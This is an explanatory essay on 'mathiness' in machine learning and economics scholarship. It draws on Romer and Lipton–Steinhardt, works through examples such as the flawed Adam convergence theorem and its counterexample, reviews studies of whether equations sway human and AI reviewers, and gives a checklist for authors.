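# Avoiding mathiness in machine learning and AI safety papers

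## What mathiness is and the forms it takes

Mathiness is the mixing of formal and informal claims without saying how they relate, so that each makes the other seem more credible. A formal claim is precise enough to prove or refute from stated definitions and assumptions. An informal claim describes a system, a method or the world in ordinary language, and a formal claim may or may not support it. The economist Paul Romer coined the word in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt brought it to machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They meant equations and theorems that make a paper look rigorous but don't support its main claim, even if every equation is correct.

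### Romer's two links

Romer wants mathematical theory to link words tightly to symbols, so that a term means the same thing in the prose as in the equations, and to link theory tightly to observation, so that a symbol stands for something people can measure. Mathiness looks the same on the page because it also combines prose with equations, but its loose links leave "ample room for slippage".

Romer's example of good practice is Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory. Solow used the word "capital" for a single variable that corresponds to figures in the national income accounts and to actual machines and buildings. A reader who doubts a claim about capital knows which equation to check and which data to collect. Romer gives the same credit to "human capital" in Gary Becker's 1962 theory of wages.

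Romer's bad example is a 2010 article by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, who added a new input to production and labelled it "location". He objects that the quantity has no unit of measurement and that the term refers to nothing a person could observe. Other economists had already given the word precise meanings in theories of product differentiation and economic geography, but McGrattan and Prescott's equations are completely different from the ones in those theories, so neither meaning applies. They also assert, without explanation, that a country's supply of location is proportional to its number of residents. Readers can't tell from the equations why output should rise if the population grows while the number of working-age adults stays the same, or whether one more retiree of 70 adds as much location as one more child of five.

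The contrast may be less sharp than Romer makes it. Equitable Growth's *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, "Mathiness", and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations* quotes the economics blogger Noah Smith, who thought Romer had a point but doubted that earlier models did much better. Smith grants that Solow's capital corresponds to structures, machines and vehicles. But Solow's model leaves a large unexplained residual, economists attribute part of it to "human capital", and Smith asks whether anyone can really measure human capital. He sees no huge difference between it and location. His objection seems fair against Becker's human capital but not against Solow's capital, which suggests that tightness comes in degrees, with "capital" near one end, "location" near the other and much respectable theory in between.

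### The charge in machine learning

Lipton and Steinhardt wrote their paper for a workshop on debates in machine learning at ICML 2018, one of the field's main conferences. They describe four trends:

1. Authors present speculation as if it were explanation.
2. Authors fail to identify which of their changes produced an improvement.
3. Mathiness.
4. Authors misuse language, for instance by giving technical terms suggestive names.

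"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" defines mathiness as "the use of mathematics that obfuscates or impresses rather than clarifies". Its longer account, which is closer to Romer's, is that when authors mix mathematical and ordinary statements "without a clear accounting of their relationship", vague definitions can hide problems in the theory, and the appearance of technical depth can make weak arguments in the prose seem stronger.

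Lipton and Steinhardt quote Romer's definition but leave out its last clause, which concerns slippage between theoretical and empirical statements. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they cite Romer when they ask authors to make clear how theoretical analysis relates to intuitive or empirical claims. In machine learning, the link between theoretical and empirical statements probably matters more than the one between words and symbols, since so many headline claims are empirical claims that a method works.

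Lipton and Steinhardt's short definition is also wider than Romer's. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, a review of the 2015 debate, reports that Dietz Vollrath distinguished Romer's target from "decorative math", by which he meant features that authors add to a simple model although they change none of its conclusions. Such features can impress without clarifying, so they fit Lipton and Steinhardt's definition. Under the definition at the start of this section, they are mathiness only where a reader could take them as support for the headline claim.

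The two papers also differ over the causes of mathiness. Romer attributes it to academic politics. Growth theorists had split between models in which firms take prices as given and models of monopolistic competition, in which firms have some power to set prices. In *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, a post on his website, he compares the choice to the one between an Earth-centred and a Sun-centred solar system, and he accuses the price-taking camp of using mathiness to defend its position. Romer was himself a party to the dispute, since his own models used monopolistic competition. Lipton and Steinhardt, who accuse no faction, speculate (their word) that the causes include complacency in a successful field, rapid growth since about 2012, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and incentives from the press and investors.

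A reader can judge a paper without knowing its author's motives, by checking whether its words are tightly linked to its math. Romer himself moved toward this view. Andolfatto (2015) quotes him as offering "a critique of a style" and not of the assumptions or structure of other people's models, a clarification that Andolfatto thought softened Romer's first position.

Lipton and Steinhardt took their examples from their own work and from established researchers they admire, because the attention would have hurt junior authors, who could not have replied on equal terms. They add that showing one of these patterns does not make a paper bad. Examples chosen this way are good evidence that capable researchers fall into these patterns, but not of how often they do. Lipton and Steinhardt label their claim that the patterns are becoming more common as speculation.

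### Spurious theorems

A spurious theorem is one that authors include to lend a paper authority, even though its conclusion does not support the paper's main claim. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work. *Learning Fast-Mixing Models for Structured Prediction* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2015) uses Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. Researchers run these chains to draw samples from distributions too complicated to sample directly. A chain is useful only once it has mixed, meaning its state no longer depends on where it started. Mixing can take a very long time, and it is hard to tell whether it has happened.

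Their remedy was to build the model out of chains that must mix fast. Take a complicated chain with transition matrix $A$ and a simple distribution $u$. At each step, restart from $u$ with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise move according to $A$:

$$\tilde{A} = (1-\epsilon)A + \epsilon\, u\mathbb{1}^{\top}$$

This is a strong Doeblin chain. A restart erases the chain's dependence on its past, so the chain needs only on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps to mix, even if $A$ alone mixes slowly. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is roughly a hundred steps. The learning algorithm adjusts the parameters of $A$ and $u$ to maximize the likelihood of the training data under the chain's stationary distribution.

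Steinhardt and Liang also generalise the construction to a *staged* strong Doeblin chain, which moves through several stages, for example a restart, then a spell under a simple chain, then a longer spell under a complex one. They prove that the staged chain also mixes quickly, provided it returns to the restart stage reasonably often. But the learning algorithm uses the plain chain. The staged chain appears only in a second experiment, on inferring logical formulas from examples of inputs and outputs, where they say they are setting learning aside and using the chain as a search procedure. On the hardest of five program-verification tasks, it took 31 seconds on average, against 52 with plain random restarts. The experiment measured how long the search took to find a formula, not the mixing time that the theorem bounds.

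*Troubling Trends* concludes that the staged discussion has "limited relevance to the proposed learning algorithm" but might give readers a sense of theoretical depth. The criticism is rightly mild, because the staged chain served a purpose, and one sentence telling readers that the learning algorithm does not use it would have removed most of the problem. Lipton and Steinhardt also call spurious theorems ubiquitous. They cite the convergence theorem in the paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks, but one famous paper is weak evidence that such theorems are ubiquitous.

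### Claims that are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal

Training a neural network means searching for parameter values that make its error small. At a local minimum, the error rises in every direction, while at a saddle point it rises in some directions and falls in others. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points are the main difficulty in training, rather than local minima with high error. They based this partly on a statement about Gaussian random fields, which are random functions whose values follow a bell curve. In high dimensions, they write, all local minima "are likely to have an error very close to" that of the global minimum, the lowest point.

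Lipton and Steinhardt could not determine what this statement amounts to. Write $\Delta_N$ for the gap in error between a typical local minimum and the global one in $N$ dimensions. The claim may be asymptotic:

$$\Delta_N \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

A mathematician could try to prove that. Or the claim may be numerical, meaning that $\Delta_N$ is small for the usual settings of the problem, in which case a reader needs to know which settings and how small. Lipton and Steinhardt's best guess is that it is partly numerical. As written, the sentence sounds like a theorem, but readers can't tell whether to ask for a proof or a measurement.

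The physics paper behind it does not resolve the matter. In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) calculated the average number of critical points (places where the landscape is flat) at each height and for each share of downhill directions. Lower critical points have fewer downhill directions, and below a certain height the typical critical point is a minimum. Most minima sit at one characteristic height, but that height need not be close to the lowest point, and Bray and Dean state no theorem about the gap between the two. They also measure height per dimension, so in $N$ dimensions a gap that looks small on their scale is $N$ times larger in total.

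Dauphin and colleagues were careful about an assumption gap, a difference between the conditions under which a result holds and those of the system it is supposed to describe. Bray and Dean's calculation is for random Gaussian landscapes, which are not the error landscapes of neural networks. Dauphin and colleagues raised this question themselves and tested it by training a small network with a single hidden layer on reduced versions of two image collections. They located the network's critical points and found that those with higher error had a larger share of downhill directions, much as in Bray and Dean's calculation. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that this broader point is more clearly stated and has an experiment behind it. The main claim therefore has some support that does not depend on the ambiguous sentence, though it comes from one small network.

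### Theorems cited without pertinence

Authors sometimes cite a theorem in passing without showing that it bears on their argument. Lipton and Steinhardt's example is the no-free-lunch theorem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains it with an example in which someone guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories. Any rule for guessing, sensible or absurd, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over all eight, every rule is wrong half the time.

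*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows the general version using only counting. If there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, and the learner has seen the correct labels of $m$ inputs, then $k^{n-m}$ labelling rules agree with the data. For any unseen input, each of the $k$ labels is correct under exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those rules. For example, with eight inputs, two labels and six inputs seen, four rules remain, and on each unseen input two of them give one label and two give the other.

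The result depends on giving all the possibilities equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that this amounts to assuming a random universe in which nobody can learn anything. Without equal weighting, we can still prove the weaker result that no method that works from data alone does well in every situation where some other such method would. This still allows guarantees for the many standard methods that take both data and a class of candidate rules chosen by the user. Learning theorists can prove that such a method does well relative to that class.

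According to Lipton and Steinhardt, authors commonly invoke the no free lunch theorem to justify heuristic methods without guarantees, even though the theorem does not rule out procedures with guarantees. They give no examples of such papers, but McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, names some that misuse a related theorem about optimisation. Under that theorem, all search methods that use only the values at the points they have tried perform equally well on average over every possible function on a fixed search space.

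One highly cited paper in McDermott's collection reports that a new method did very well against its rivals, then adds that by the no free lunch theorem it must equal them on average. McDermott finds such remarks correct but often superfluous, and sometimes included "perhaps as a show of respectability". He partly blames reviewers, since authors may be right to expect one of them to bring up the theorem. A paper on traffic simulation goes further, concluding that because algorithms performed differently across 42 experiments, the theorem was proved valid in that field. The theorem is about all possible functions, so 42 problems are far too few for it to apply, and a theorem does not need experimental confirmation.

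McDermott also points out a slip of the kind Romer described. Researchers often take the no free lunch theorems to mean that an algorithm needs "domain knowledge" to beat random search. In the mathematics, a domain is any subset of the possible functions, but readers think of an application area, such as vehicle routing or bioinformatics, and conclude that each area needs its own specialised algorithm. That conclusion does not follow, because one algorithm could do well on the problems people care about in every area and do badly only on functions that nobody wants to optimise.

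### Errors and misleading names

A wrong proof is not mathiness. Romer's example is a 2009 paper by Robert Lucas, one of the economists he criticises. A proof in the paper requires $\alpha/\gamma < 1$, but on the same page Lucas has $\gamma = \alpha\gamma/(\gamma+\delta)$, which gives $\alpha = \gamma + \delta$. Since all three quantities are positive, $\alpha/\gamma$ must be greater than 1. Romer says that such oversights are distressingly easy to make and that this one is not a sign of mathiness. He is worried because no colleague, reviewer or editor caught it.

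He judges a 2014 paper by Lucas and Benjamin Moll more harshly. Their model settles at a positive growth rate $g^*$ if they make an assumption about initial knowledge that is hard to justify. So they offer a substitute, in which initial knowledge is bounded and new knowledge arrives at an arbitrarily low rate $\beta$, and they call the two versions "observationally equivalent". Let $g_\beta(T)$ be growth at date $T$ in the substitute version. Romer points out that the answer depends on which limit comes first:

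$$\lim_{\beta \to 0}\,\lim_{T \to \infty} g_\beta(T) = g^*, \qquad \lim_{T \to \infty}\,\lim_{\beta \to 0} g_\beta(T) = 0$$

An economist observes growth at a particular date, and however late that date is, growth is close to zero if $\beta$ is low enough. Data would therefore distinguish the two versions. The fault is in the phrase "observationally equivalent", which depends on the authors choosing the order of limits that suits them.

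A proof checker would have caught the slip in the 2009 paper, but it would not have flagged either of these limits. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty with computer-formalised arguments to the translation between the encoded concepts and the human ones.

Misleading terminology is harder to separate from mathiness. Lipton and Steinhardt list it as a separate trend, and much of it involves no theorem. For example, "deconvolution" properly means reversing a convolution, but deep learning researchers use it for a different operation, and "reading comprehension" has come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. Yet Romer's complaint about "location" is partly about a name. A bad name turns into mathiness when authors prove something about the quantity they have defined and readers take it as a result about what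 the word ordinarily means. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a literature in which "fairness" and "opportunity" denote simple statistics of a model's predictions, and policymakers come away misinformed about how easily engineers can build ethical requirements into a system. A theorem about one of those statistics doesn't establish the informal claim that the system treats people fairly.

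## Whether extra equations win over readers and reviewers

Early in Zachary Lipton's PhD, an experienced postdoc told him that his paper needed more equations. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, the postdoc wasn't endorsing the system, only observing that equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth, even when they are hard to decipher. Lipton and Steinhardt also suspect that less experienced reviewers are more likely to "be fooled by spurious theorems". If the postdoc was right, authors gain by adding mathematics that supports nothing, and they have little reason to follow advice to leave it out. One anecdote can't establish whether he was right, but several researchers have measured parts of the effect he described.

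### An experiment with a meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) is the most direct test. Kimmo Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that people in his new field were too impressed by mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each 50 cents for about five minutes' work. All reported a postgraduate degree (a master's for 88%) and some experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of each from 0 to 100.

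Eriksson randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentions sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain in points |
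|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 (not significant) |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 (not significant) |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain was modest, a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect was at least as strong in people who had read more than 100 research reports as in people who had read 10 to 100.

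Machine learning reviewers mostly come from the first group in the table, so the experiment gives no evidence that equations fool them, but it doesn't rule that out. With 69 people, the true effect in that group could plausibly be anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about three. The task was also very different from reviewing, since a reviewer has the whole paper and usually knows something about the subject. And a spurious theorem is normally correct and on topic, which makes it harder to spot. Someone with a mathematics degree can see at a glance that an equation about reaction times doesn't belong in an abstract about foraging, but would have to read much more closely to notice that a theorem about one Markov chain doesn't apply to the chain that the learning algorithm uses.

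### Equations and citations

Equations seem to deter readers after a paper is published. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted the equations set on their own lines in all 649 papers that three leading ecology and evolution journals published in 1998, and the citations each paper had received by May 2011, excluding self-citations. Each extra equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations.

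Most of the loss came from non-theoretical articles, which cited a paper 35% less for each extra equation per page. Theoretical articles showed no clear change. Fawcett and Higginson classed a citing article as theoretical if its title or abstract contained the word "model", apart from some common empirical uses. This rough test was right for 84.5% of a sample of 200 articles. Equations in an appendix made no measurable difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer citations to 52% more, so the data don't rule out a sizeable loss.

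Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, objected that papers with more equations also contain more theory. Biologists may be less interested in theory, perhaps rationally, since most proposed theories are probably wrong. Citation counts alone can't show whether readers are avoiding the equations or the theory. Gibbons also refitted the model so that the effect could differ between journals, which described the data better. In *The American Naturalist*, the more theoretical of the journals, each extra equation per page was associated with 2.1 times as many citations, compared with 0.7 times as many across all three journals in the simpler analysis. The 28% figure therefore averages over quite different readerships, and it is a poor guide to what would happen if an author deleted an equation.

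Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, accepted the pattern but blamed the readers' training. They also doubted that citations measure understanding, since many papers cite others only to show awareness of the field. Their own work illustrates the risk of leaving mathematics out. They had once described a model of malaria immunity entirely in analogies, but they never managed to formalize it and came to consider it "essentially useless" for further development.

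Higginson and Fawcett answered their critics in *Reply to Chitnis and Smith, Fernandes, Gibbons, and Kane* (2012), arguing that authors should explain their theory more fully rather than cut equations. In *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (2016), they stress that they had measured equations per page rather than the total number of equations, so an author can lower the density by adding explanation. That is sensible advice, but nobody in this exchange tested whether adding explanation restores the lost citations.

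The 2016 comment was part of a second dispute, about physics. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas collected data from *Physical Review Letters* and found no relationship between equations and citations. Higginson and Fawcett ran a regression on the same data and found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page. Kollmer and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, answered that citation data are too noisy to show that mathematics is to blame. But noise doesn't rule out a small average effect in a large sample. Gibbons's objection is more serious, and it applies to physics too. Still, taken at face value, the smaller drop in citations in physics (6%, compared with 28% in biology) is what we'd expect if Chitnis and Smith are right about training.

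None of this contradicts the postdoc, because every paper in these samples had already passed review. Equations could help a paper pass review and still put off readers. Reviewers could even help produce the pattern by letting weaker papers through because the mathematics impressed them. Published papers with many equations would then be weaker on average and earn fewer citations.

### Scores at a machine learning conference

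In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) analysed submissions from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. For 8,624 papers from 2025 that had a separate score for contribution, they compared that score with the number of equations a program extracted from each paper. They capped the count at ten to limit extraction errors.

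Contribution scores rose only slightly with the number of equations. The rank correlation was 0.054 and the Pearson correlation was 0.038, so a linear relationship with equation counts explains about 0.14% of the variation in scores. The relationship is statistically significant because the sample is so large. Jung and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 1.09 but don't define the two outcomes it compares. The number of tables had a stronger relationship with contribution scores, with a rank correlation of 0.093. Equations had no significant relationship with the novelty scores that reviewers gave in 2022 and 2023.

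As Jung and colleagues acknowledge, these results are correlational. Papers with a real theoretical result tend to contain more equations and may deserve a higher score. If so, even the small correlation overstates how much padding would raise scores. However, the cap treats a paper with sixty equations like one with ten, so it could hide a stronger relationship among heavily mathematical papers. The data give little support to the idea that adding equations does much to win over the average reviewer, although it might still sway some reviewers and irritate others.

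Jung and colleagues nevertheless conclude that tables and equations aid both novelty and contribution, though their own results don't support the claim that equations aid novelty. They also advise researchers whose papers score low to write concisely with tables and equations. This advice, which matches the postdoc's, rests on a correlation of about 0.05.

### What AI reviewers reward

*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) cites an estimate that about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. An author who wants to impress reviewers may now be writing partly for a language model.

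Language models do score papers higher for style. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that having a model rewrite papers could significantly raise their scores from AI reviewers, which they call paper laundering. In a similar experiment in *LLM-REVal* (2025), a model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content, and review scores rose as it polished more of each paper.

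*Surface or Substance?* (Al-Amodi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden, tests something closer to mathematics. Al-Amodi had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, score abstracts submitted to ICLR 2024 on a scale from 1 to 100. Removing exact figures and claims about scale, such as the size of a dataset, lowered scores by 1.97 points on average. Adding plausible figures to abstracts that had none raised scores by 1.64 points. These shifts are small, the model is old, and the thesis tested numbers rather than equations. A reported improvement of 23% also gives reviewers information, which Eriksson's equation did not, so a reviewer who prefers the abstract with the figure isn't necessarily being fooled.

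How often AI reviewers engage with mathematics depends on the model. In *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of reviewing behaviour, 75.8% of GPT-5's reviews engaged substantively with equations or formal results, compared with 42.7% of human reviews. The rates for DeepSeek and Gemma were lower than the human rate. A review that engages with an equation may be criticising it, so these rates don't show that mathematics raises a paper's score.

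Newer models also draw on appendices more than human reviewers do. Chitnis and Smith warned that reviewers are less likely to check equations in an appendix, and human reviews support this, at least for appendices in general. Ghosh and colleagues found that only 8.4% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised at ICLR from 2021 to 2024 drew on the appendix, compared with 62% for four GPT and Claude models released in 2026. The share in human reviews rose to 27.6% in the latest round, probably because reviewers use these models.

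This may make it harder to hide a weak theorem in an appendix, but Ghosh and colleagues also found that the models almost never criticise a paper's opening pages, where authors frame the problem and argue that it matters. Human reviewers often do criticise those pages. Mathiness is a mismatch between the framing and the formal result, so a reviewer who checks the theorem closely but accepts the framing could easily miss it.

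None of these experiments tested whether adding a correct but irrelevant theorem to a paper changes its score. Such a test would be the counterpart of Eriksson's experiment and would be inexpensive to run on AI reviewers.

### The market for lemons and cheap proofs

Romer was more worried about what happens after readers have learned to distrust mathematics. He borrowed the economist George Akerlof's idea of a market for lemons, in which used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and so offer only an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. In Romer's version, readers who keep finding mathiness where they hoped for theory start to discount every paper with symbols in it. Authors who work hard to connect their symbols to the world then get no more credit than authors who don't, so they stop producing theory.

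The point at which readers give up is easy to write down. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of mathematical papers contain theory that supports their claims, that such theory is worth $v$ to a reader, and that it costs the reader $c$ to find out whether a given paper contains it. Close reading is worthwhile only if

$$qv > c$$

If $q$ falls below $c/v$, readers stop checking, and careful authors lose their reward.

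The biology data only partly fit Romer's argument. Non-theorists behave as if they discount equations, but theorists still cite papers full of them. Readers who can judge theory with little effort have a low $c$, and they can sustain a smaller market among themselves. Eriksson's non-mathematicians don't fit the argument, since they rated abstracts higher when nonsense math was added. Romer's argument requires readers to find out that a paper has wasted their time, which they can't do from five minutes with an abstract.

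AI systems can now easily write correct proofs that a proof checker, a program that verifies each step, can confirm. This removes much of the work of checking whether a theorem is true, but readers still have to check whether it bears on the paper's claim. Lipton and Steinhardt's example of Adam, a training method, shows the difference. The convergence proof in the Adam paper later turned out to be wrong, and a proof checker would have rejected it. But the theorem was about convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, while the paper was mainly about non-convex problems such as training neural networks. Even with a corrected and checked proof, the theorem would have covered only convex problems.

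If proofs become easier to produce and check, close reading could become more or less worthwhile across the field. Suppose good theory is worth ten hours to a reader, checking a proof takes two hours, and working out its relevance to the claim takes one. Close reading is then worthwhile if $q$, the share of papers with good theory, is at least 30%. If a computer has already checked the proof, reading takes one hour and the threshold falls to 10%, so readers can tolerate much more decorative math before they give up. But decorative math also becomes easier to produce. A correct theorem is no longer evidence that its author had the skill and patience to prove it, so $q$ may fall faster than the threshold. Easier proofs could also raise $q$ if authors use them to prove results that were too laborious to prove under more realistic assumptions.

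Which effect is stronger depends on what people ask the systems to do. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) describe a system of AI agents for writing papers on machine learning theory. They cite mathiness as one of the field's faults, and they designed the system to align its mathematics with its experiments. One of its planning agents pushes for rigorous and potentially novel theory, which could produce either real theory or more decoration. In its stricter modes the system can check that a paper's claims are traceable, but Abdelmoneum and colleagues warn that such checks don't guarantee scientific correctness. They think that local correctness can often be checked, but that no single automatic score can yet reliably measure the value of a piece of research. How long a reader spends working out what a theorem has to do with the claim therefore still depends mostly on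 the author.

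## How to decide what mathematics to include and how to write it

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on each explanation in a draft to predict something or to get a system working. If they wouldn't, a theorem attached to that explanation is probably there to please reviewers. Authors may struggle to answer honestly about a theorem that took them a month to prove, so it helps to break the question into smaller ones that somebody else could check.

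### A procedure for authors and reviewers

1. State the headline claim in one sentence. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, asks authors in its paper checklist to put their contributions and important assumptions in the abstract and introduction, and to claim no more generality than their results support.
2. Restate the theorem in words, with every assumption. NeurIPS asks for the full set, and Knuth, Larrabee and Roberts (1989), in *Mathematical Writing*, advise that a theorem should usually make sense without the text before it.
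3. For each assumption, write down whether the real system meets it. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, both ask authors to consider how their assumptions might fail in practice and what would follow.
4. Delete the theorem and see whether any claim loses support. Lipton and Steinhardt don't list this step, but it follows from their account of spurious theorems. It is also the counterpart of the ablation studies they recommend for experiments, in which researchers remove one component of a method and see whether performance falls.
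5. Put realistic numbers into the theorem. The NeurIPS checklist has no such item, although a correct and relevant bound can still be too loose to exclude anything.
6. Label each statement as proved, measured or conjectured. Lipton and Steinhardt ask authors to separate speculation from evidence and to make clear which problems are still open. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a method for training neural networks, because its authors kept their speculation about sexual reproduction inside a section headed "Motivation".
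7. Keep the theorem in the main text if the headline claim depends on it. Move it to an appendix if it supports a lesser claim or if only specialists need it. Otherwise cut it.

A reviewer can do all of this from the paper alone, and if the assumptions are impossible to find, saying so is a useful review comment. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers also ask themselves whether they might have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. For mathematics, reviewers can similarly ask whether they would have accepted the paper without the theorem. If not, they should check that the theorem is about the headline claim.

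In a theory paper, the theorem is often the main claim, so the paper can't do without it. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers not to penalise such papers for lacking experiments, which seems right. It also tells them to weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature. That is a weak check on an assumption gap, because a whole literature can share an unrealistic assumption.

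### The Adam theorem as a failing case

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced what is now the default method for training neural networks. Their headline claim is that Adam is efficient and works well in practice on large problems. At each step $t$, Adam takes the gradient $g_t$ (the slope of the loss) and updates two running averages, one of gradients and one of squared gradients. It then moves the parameters $x$ by their ratio. Leaving out two minor corrections:

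$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

Their theorem is about regret, the total loss Adam incurs minus the total loss of the best fixed $x$ in hindsight. Under the assumptions below, it states that the average regret over $T$ steps shrinks to zero at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The right-hand column relies partly on training settings that Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, collected from the reports on several language models.

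| Assumption | Does neural network training meet it? |
|---|---|
| Every loss function is convex | No |
| Gradients never exceed a fixed size | Not in general, though the developers of GPT-3 and Llama 2 clipped large gradients |
| Adam's parameter values stay within a fixed distance of each other | Nobody knows in advance, since this concerns Adam's own path |
| The step size $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ | Rarely; GPT-3 and Llama 2 used a cosine schedule that ended at 10% of the peak |
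| $\beta_1$ decays towards zero | No; developers usually fix it at 0.9 |
| $\beta_1^2/\sqrt{\beta_2} < 1$ | Yes; it is 0.81 at the default settings |

Deleting the theorem from Kingma and Ba's Adam paper would remove its regret bound but none of the support for its headline claim, which comes from experiments. The theorem did influence one experiment, on logistic regression, a convex problem, where Kingma and Ba shrank the step size to match the theory. They also stated the theorem's limits. In the abstract they place the bound in online convex optimization, and in the section on neural networks they concede that the analysis "does not apply to non-convex problems". This is a mild case of mathiness, and a correct version of the theorem could have gone in an appendix.

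But the theorem was false. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a counterexample with a single parameter $x$ between −1 and 1. The loss at each step is linear in $x$, and its slope repeats the pattern $C, -1, -1$ for some $C > 2$. If $C = 3$, the losses over one cycle add up to $3x - x - x = x$, so the best fixed value of $x$ is $-1$.

Reddi and colleagues turn momentum off ($\beta_1 = 0$) and set $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$, which is 0.1 here. The average of squared gradients then settles into a cycle of its own:

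$$v = \frac{9 + 0.1 + 0.01}{1.11} \approx 8.21, \qquad \frac{0.9 + 0.01 + 1}{1.11} \approx 1.72, \qquad \frac{0.09 + 0.1 + 1}{1.11} \approx 1.07$$

Dividing each gradient by the square root of the matching $v$, and reversing the sign because Adam moves downhill, gives the three steps in units of $\alpha_t$:

$$-\frac{3}{\sqrt{8.21}} \approx -1.05, \qquad +\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.72}} \approx +0.76, \qquad +\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.07}} \approx +0.97$$

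The net movement is +0.68 per cycle, towards $x = +1$, the worst point available. There, Adam loses 2 more per cycle than it would at $x = -1$, so its average regret stays near 2/3 per step however long it runs. Ordinary gradient descent, which doesn't divide by anything, moves by −1 per cycle in the same units and reaches the right answer, $x = -1$.

The original proof assumed that $\sqrt{v_t}/\alpha_t$ never falls. In the counterexample, $\sqrt{v_t}$ falls from 2.86 to 1.31 to 1.04 within each cycle, because the running average gives most of its weight to the latest gradients. Adam therefore shrinks the one large, informative gradient much more than the two small ones that point the wrong way.

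Nobody trains networks with $\beta_2 = 0.1$. At the default settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the same calculation gives a net movement of about −0.52 per cycle, towards the best point. Reddi and colleagues anticipated this objection and proved more generally that for any fixed settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is some convex problem on which Adam fails. In their simulation at $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, with a slope of 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, Adam again ended up at the worst point.

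Heilman and Mohanty have since proved that Adam can fail at every pair of settings, using slopes of $2+\delta, -1, -1$ with $\delta$ small enough. By their formulas, Adam at its default settings fails on this pattern only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005, and the average regret, $2\delta/3$, is then less than 0.00004 per step, which is negligible. Rare, very large gradients, as in the simulation, are a more realistic worry.

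### What later proofs established

Later researchers closed part of the gap between the proofs' assumptions and practice. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020) proves, without assuming convexity, that Adam with suitable step sizes and decay settings approaches a critical point on smooth problems with bounded gradients.

*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also drops the bound on gradients, and explains why the counterexample seems to clash with experience. Reddi and colleagues choose the settings first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails, whereas people who train networks start with a problem and then tune the settings. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a fixed class of problems Adam converges if $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$ and $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1, though in general only to a neighbourhood of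 the critical points. Both theorems are true, and they don't conflict, because there can be a bad problem for every setting and also a good setting for every problem.

How close to 1 is close enough? If $n$ is the number of batches that make up the training data, their condition is

$$\beta_2 \ge 1 - O\!\left(\frac{1-\beta_1^n}{n^5}\right)$$

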